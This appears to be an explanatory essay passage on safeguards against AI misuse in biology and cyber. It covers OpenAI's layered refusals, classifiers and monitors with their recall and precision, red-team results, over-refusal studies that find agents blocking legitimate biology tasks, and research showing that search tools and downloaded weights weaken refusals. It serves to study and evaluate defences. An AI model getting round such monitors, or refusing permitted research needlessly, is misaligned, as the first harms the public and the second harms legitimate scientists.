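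None of the people in these cases tried to make a biological weapon. That is little reassurance, because such attacks would be rare even if AI made them considerably more likely. By Righetti's estimates, even ten years without a deliberate epidemic would be weak evidence about whether AI had raised the risk.

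## Safeguards on information and how well they tested

The attackers in the violent cases asked a chatbot questions and did the rest themselves, so some safeguards on systems that can act would not have hindered them. For example, ChatGPT agent asks its user to confirm before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In OpenAI's tests, it asked before 91% of the relevant actions and before every financial transaction. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, a "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

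These safeguards protect the user. A confirmation prompt gives her a chance to notice the wrong bicycle in the basket, and watch mode lets her see whether a web page has hijacked the agent. But someone who wants a harmful result will confirm it, and when the agent only answers a question, there is nothing to confirm. OpenAI does list watch mode among its measures against harmful requests, perhaps because users can't as easily leave many agents running unattended, but it won't stop a person who is willing to watch.

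Developers worried about misuse have therefore added content controls, which limit what information a model contains, what answers it generates and which of those answers reach the user.

### Deep research's safeguards

OpenAI filtered the training data for deep research to remove harmful material, including sensitive content that could help someone obtain CBRN weapons. It then trained the model to refuse certain requests, partly through "deliberative alignment", a method that teaches a model to apply the company's safety policies. It also added a blocklist, output filters and classifiers around the model, and monitored use of the product for abuse.

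OpenAI's published scores for disallowed requests measure the model's answers, so they don't show how much each surrounding layer caught. On the standard test, deep research gave a safe answer 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o and 99% for o1. On a harder set, it did so 89% of the time, compared with 91% for o3-mini.

Deep research scored much lower on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. OpenAI built an automatic test from conversations that red teamers had written to bring out unsafe behaviour. Deep research answered safely 67% of the time, about as often as o1 and far more often than GPT-4o (40%). The red teamers were trying to get unsafe answers, so an ordinary user would rarely see them, but a malicious user would be trying to get them too.

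OpenAI also checked whether the model refused harmless requests that sound alarming, such as translating a question about bombs into Spanish. Deep research responded appropriately to 86% of these, compared with 79% for o1. It was a little more permissive than o1 with both harmful and harmless requests.

### What ChatGPT agent added

Five months later, OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent because of the precautionary High rating in biology. The company and biosecurity experts mapped how someone might use the system to make a biological weapon. They concluded that the person would have to keep returning to it for weeks or months, which would give OpenAI time to notice them.

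OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories, which Teran, in *Risky Business*, compares to a traffic light. Red is help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use. Yellow is practical help that could serve either a vaccine or a weapon, often called "dual-use". Green is general scientific explanation. Several layers then apply to a request:

1. The model has been through training to refuse all red requests and to give only general answers to yellow ones.
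2. The system prevents the agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.
3. A fast topic classifier checks whether the content is about biology.
4. If it is, a slower reasoning model works out which category it belongs to and whether the user may see it.
5. Automated systems and human experts look for suspicious accounts. OpenAI can ban the user and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

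The classifier and the reasoning model check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Checking tool calls is particularly useful for a research assistant, because its searches may reveal more about the user's purpose than the original question.

| Layer | What OpenAI tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Prompts by red teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe (o4-mini: 77.9%) |
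| Trained refusals | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe (o4-mini: 90.5%) |
| Topic classifier | Conversations representative of real use | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

OpenAI tested account bans by sending two days of the red teamers' conversations through its review process. The process sent all the active red teamers to human reviewers, who banned them. That is a good result, but red teamers are presumably easier to spot than most malicious users because they try to provoke dangerous answers so often.

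Outside testers found weaknesses in early versions of these safeguards, and OpenAI says it patched them. Some testers had advantages a criminal would lack. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute its internal policies, versions of the model without some safeguards, and the reasoning of its safety monitors.

A user might also collect dangerous information through a series of individually harmless questions. OpenAI considered this risk low because novices had gained no significant advantage in its quizzes. But the quizzes are weak evidence for this, because each lasted an hour and OpenAI expected a real attempt to take weeks or months.

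### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of dangerous exchanges that a monitor catches. The reasoning model's recall was 83.8%, so it missed 162 out of every 1,000 of the difficult, dangerous exchanges in the test.

Precision is the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct. The reasoning model's precision was 64.7%, so about 35 of every 100 exchanges it flagged were harmless. Developers can adjust how readily a monitor flags exchanges, but a change that improves recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. OpenAI prioritized recall and warned that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

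A miss by the topic classifier matters more than a false alarm, because the reasoning model never checks a conversation that the classifier misses. A false alarm only sends a harmless conversation to the reasoning model for a second check.

Precision also depends on how common dangerous requests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the reasoning model catches 84% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 84 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in 100 would be justified.

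So the published precision does not show how many researchers OpenAI's safeguards block. Ordinary conversations are easier to judge than the hard cases in the test, which should reduce false alarms, but there are also far more ordinary conversations.

### Why the failure rates can't be multiplied

The scores may not combine reliably into one failure rate, but a simple calculation suggests that 2.4% of the red teamers' requests would succeed. The model answered 12.1% of their prompts unsafely. The classifier and the reasoning model would together catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80.4%, of dangerous content and miss the other 19.6%. Multiplying 12.1% by 19.6% gives 2.4%.

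That figure would be misleading because the three rates come from different tests. The reasoning model's score, for example, comes partly from cases OpenAI included because the previous version had failed on them.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the layers fail independently. A request that looks innocent enough to get past the model's training may well get past the monitors too. Even if every rate came from the same prompts, the combined failure rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the monitors caught everything the model let through, to 12.1%, if they caught none of it.

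A malicious user can also try repeatedly. At 2.4% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would give a 91% chance of at least one unsafe answer. But OpenAI might ban the user long before that, the monitors have several chances to catch them in each conversation, and one unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon. The real risk could be higher or lower than this estimate.

### What the safeguards cost biologists

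OpenAI's red teamers, who all had relevant PhDs, reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured this problem more systematically in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They tested 16 AI agents, each a combination of a model and the software around it, on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard.

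The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. The filters that companies place around their models caused most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

These are not error rates for everyday use, because Wintermute and colleagues chose legitimate tasks that often contained alarming words and wrote hazardous ones whose danger became clear only after analysis. They also accept that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the legitimate tasks. Still, combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more legitimate ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that developers were mostly choosing an overall level of caution and had not found a good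 way to tell the two kinds of task apart.

Filtering training data can also make a model less useful. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) applied three filters to an open collection of coronavirus research. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the collection and the broadest removed 70.40%. A model trained without most of that research would be a poor assistant in a pandemic.

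These safeguards also slow down some people who work on biodefense. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes how AI could help expert teams identify threats earlier and develop countermeasures. The company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a research model for biology, in April 2026.

More precise training should make agents refuse fewer harmless requests. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a search agent that refused fewer than 15% of the prompts in a test of over-refusal, while another agent refused more than twice as many. The difference probably came from a reward for helpfulness during training.

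OpenAI's other remedy is trusted access, which gives vetted scientists a less restricted version of the system. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it was building a programme that would answer these scientists' dual-use questions in detail but still block help with weapons. It said it would consider applicants' biosafety and security controls as well as their intended use.

This seems fair to researchers, but it gives the most help to people who already have laboratories and practical skill, so they could do the most harm with it. Safety then depends largely on the vetting. OpenAI thought the remaining risk was minimal because its conditions were strict, while Teran considered it an open question how the vetting would work.

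### What searching changes

Filtering keeps dangerous material out of a model's training, but an AI research assistant can find the same material on the web. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained several fairly small models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

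O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did badly when they had to answer from memory but well when they could read the relevant summary. Adding a training method that disrupts a model's processing of such topics made the summaries much less useful to these models.

The test's design partly explains the result, because O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the summary to hand. The result shows that a filtered model can still understand text it is given, but not that it could find the right paper or combine several, which is where a research assistant might help.

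O'Brien and colleagues also raise the objection that the user could have searched for the material himself. This objection is strongest for simple lookups like those they tested.

Searching may also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small models with downloadable weights and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with and without access to Wikipedia or the open web. On two sets of harmful requests, all five models refused less often when they could search. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to between 85% and 89% on one set, and from 75% to between 57% and 68% on the other, depending on the search system.

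In a closer study of one of the small models, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and better search results made little further difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and summarise may lead a model to focus on completing a request instead of judging whether to fulfil it. Reminding the models about ethics and safety usually recovered only part of the loss.

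These models are small and old, but *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for commercial research assistants. Its 2,400 hazardous questions cover 12 disciplines, including law and economics as well as the natural sciences. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of them, and o3 Deep Research refused 45.0%. On a separate set of harmless questions, o3 refused 16.8% and Deep Research refused none, so Deep Research may have been more likely to answer questions of any kind.

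Google's Gemini seemed to show the opposite pattern, with Gemini 3.1 Pro refusing 58.0% of questions and Gemini Deep Research refusing 63.1%. But the figures for Gemini Deep Research are inconsistent. Li and colleagues scored each answer for harm and counted refusals as zero, so the average over all questions should equal the share answered times the average score of those answers. For o3 Deep Research, that gives 0.55 × 2.93, or 1.61, close to the reported 1.60. For Gemini Deep Research, it gives 0.369 × 3.01, or 1.11, but the reported figure is 1.86. At least one of the Gemini numbers must be wrong, and if it is the refusal rate, Gemini may not be an exception.

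Li and colleagues also added two freely available research frameworks to three models. Refusal rates fell by 6 to 42 percentage points in all six combinations.

The most recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four OpenAI models in five scientific agents, which connect a model to databases and specialised software. They made 50 harmful chemistry requests, each three times, and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer. For GPT-5.2, the share was 2% without an agent and between 2% and 72% with one, depending on the agent. The largest increase was 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna. For GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, no agent raised the share.

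That improvement held for plain requests but not for deliberate attempts to get around the refusals. Lee and colleagues also used an AI model to judge the answers and did not have chemists check whether the advice would work. Because these agents do more than search, the study can't isolate the effect of retrieval.

The studies suggest that adding search or other tools often weakens refusals but doesn't have to. Developers can't assume that a research assistant will refuse harmful requests as reliably as the model it is built on, so they have to test the whole product.

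### Safeguards in late 2026

OpenAI has changed its safeguards since it published the scores for ChatGPT agent. It used a new kind of safety training called "safe-completions" for GPT-5, and applied its safeguards for High capability in biology to the reasoning version of that model.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse. They monitor the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. According to the AI security company NeuralTrust, if these numbers suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. NeuralTrust also says that GPT-5.6 kept the combination of a fast topic classifier and a slower reasoning model, and that this combination covered both cybersecurity and biology.

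OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber and launched it with tighter limits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could ask the model for defensive work such as code review but could not ask it to create exploits. OpenAI planned to let trusted users in a programme called Daybreak do more. Both restrictions concern what the model will produce and for whom, so a developer could apply them equally well to a system that only answers questions.

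OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra responds to harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If so, developers can sometimes make a model safer without making it less useful.

Developers increasingly present such measures as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI made an argument of this kind for ChatGPT agent in 2025. It claimed that the safeguards would prevent severe harm, that the company would detect any dangerous help that got through and respond before severe harm resulted, and that security controls would make it harder to steal a version without safety training.

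OpenAI's claim about prevention is worded almost as a bound: "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". But it covers only the pathways that OpenAI had thought of. The company also acknowledged that someone might find a new way past the safeguards after release. It argued that the remaining risk was acceptably small because such discoveries would be difficult and it could respond to them. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the product, but it is about likelihood and depends on OpenAI continuing to watch its users.

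NeuralTrust describes similar reasoning for GPT-5.6. Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so OpenAI places barriers along the chain. Laws now also cover how developers manage these risks. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI explains how it assesses and reduces them under a California law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act.

### Models anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Users can leave out the classifiers and train the copy further to remove its refusals. The developer can't ban these users, has no record of their questions, and can't recall the copies after discovering a problem.

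O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones, and the gap has since narrowed. A safeguard on a leading commercial model may therefore provide months of protection against misuse of a given level of capability, and much less against someone who can make do with an older model.

Filtering training data is one of the few protections that stay with a downloaded model, since a user can't easily extract knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, but no defence in the study withstood every attack.

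However, a user can connect a downloaded model to a search engine, which gives it access to much of what the filter removed. Filtering is therefore more useful for a model that works from memory than for one that does research. With a closed model, the developer keeps some control over retrieval, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult sensitive databases only for trusted users.

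### Protections outside AI

Protections that don't depend on the AI also apply to people who use downloaded models. The main example in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected this screening to remove most of the added risk in their scenario if companies also protected their AI models. In June 2025, OpenAI called for stronger screening and for systems to detect new pathogens early, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*.

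Wintermute and colleagues also describe refusals as one of several barriers, along with DNA screening, oversight by research institutions and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. They expect harmful use would require repeated exchanges with an AI and feedback from a real laboratory. That would give people outside the AI company a chance to notice, particularly if the user depends on suppliers or colleagues.

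DNA screening and safeguards on AI models also support each other. OpenAI says its systems should always block requests for help evading DNA screening, presumably because such information could weaken the screening.

Screening, like the controls on nuclear materials, works no matter where the buyer got his plan, but only if he needs something that suppliers can control. It doesn't protect against someone who wants to find a stranger's address or a flaw in a web server, so in those cases much more depends on what information the AI will provide.
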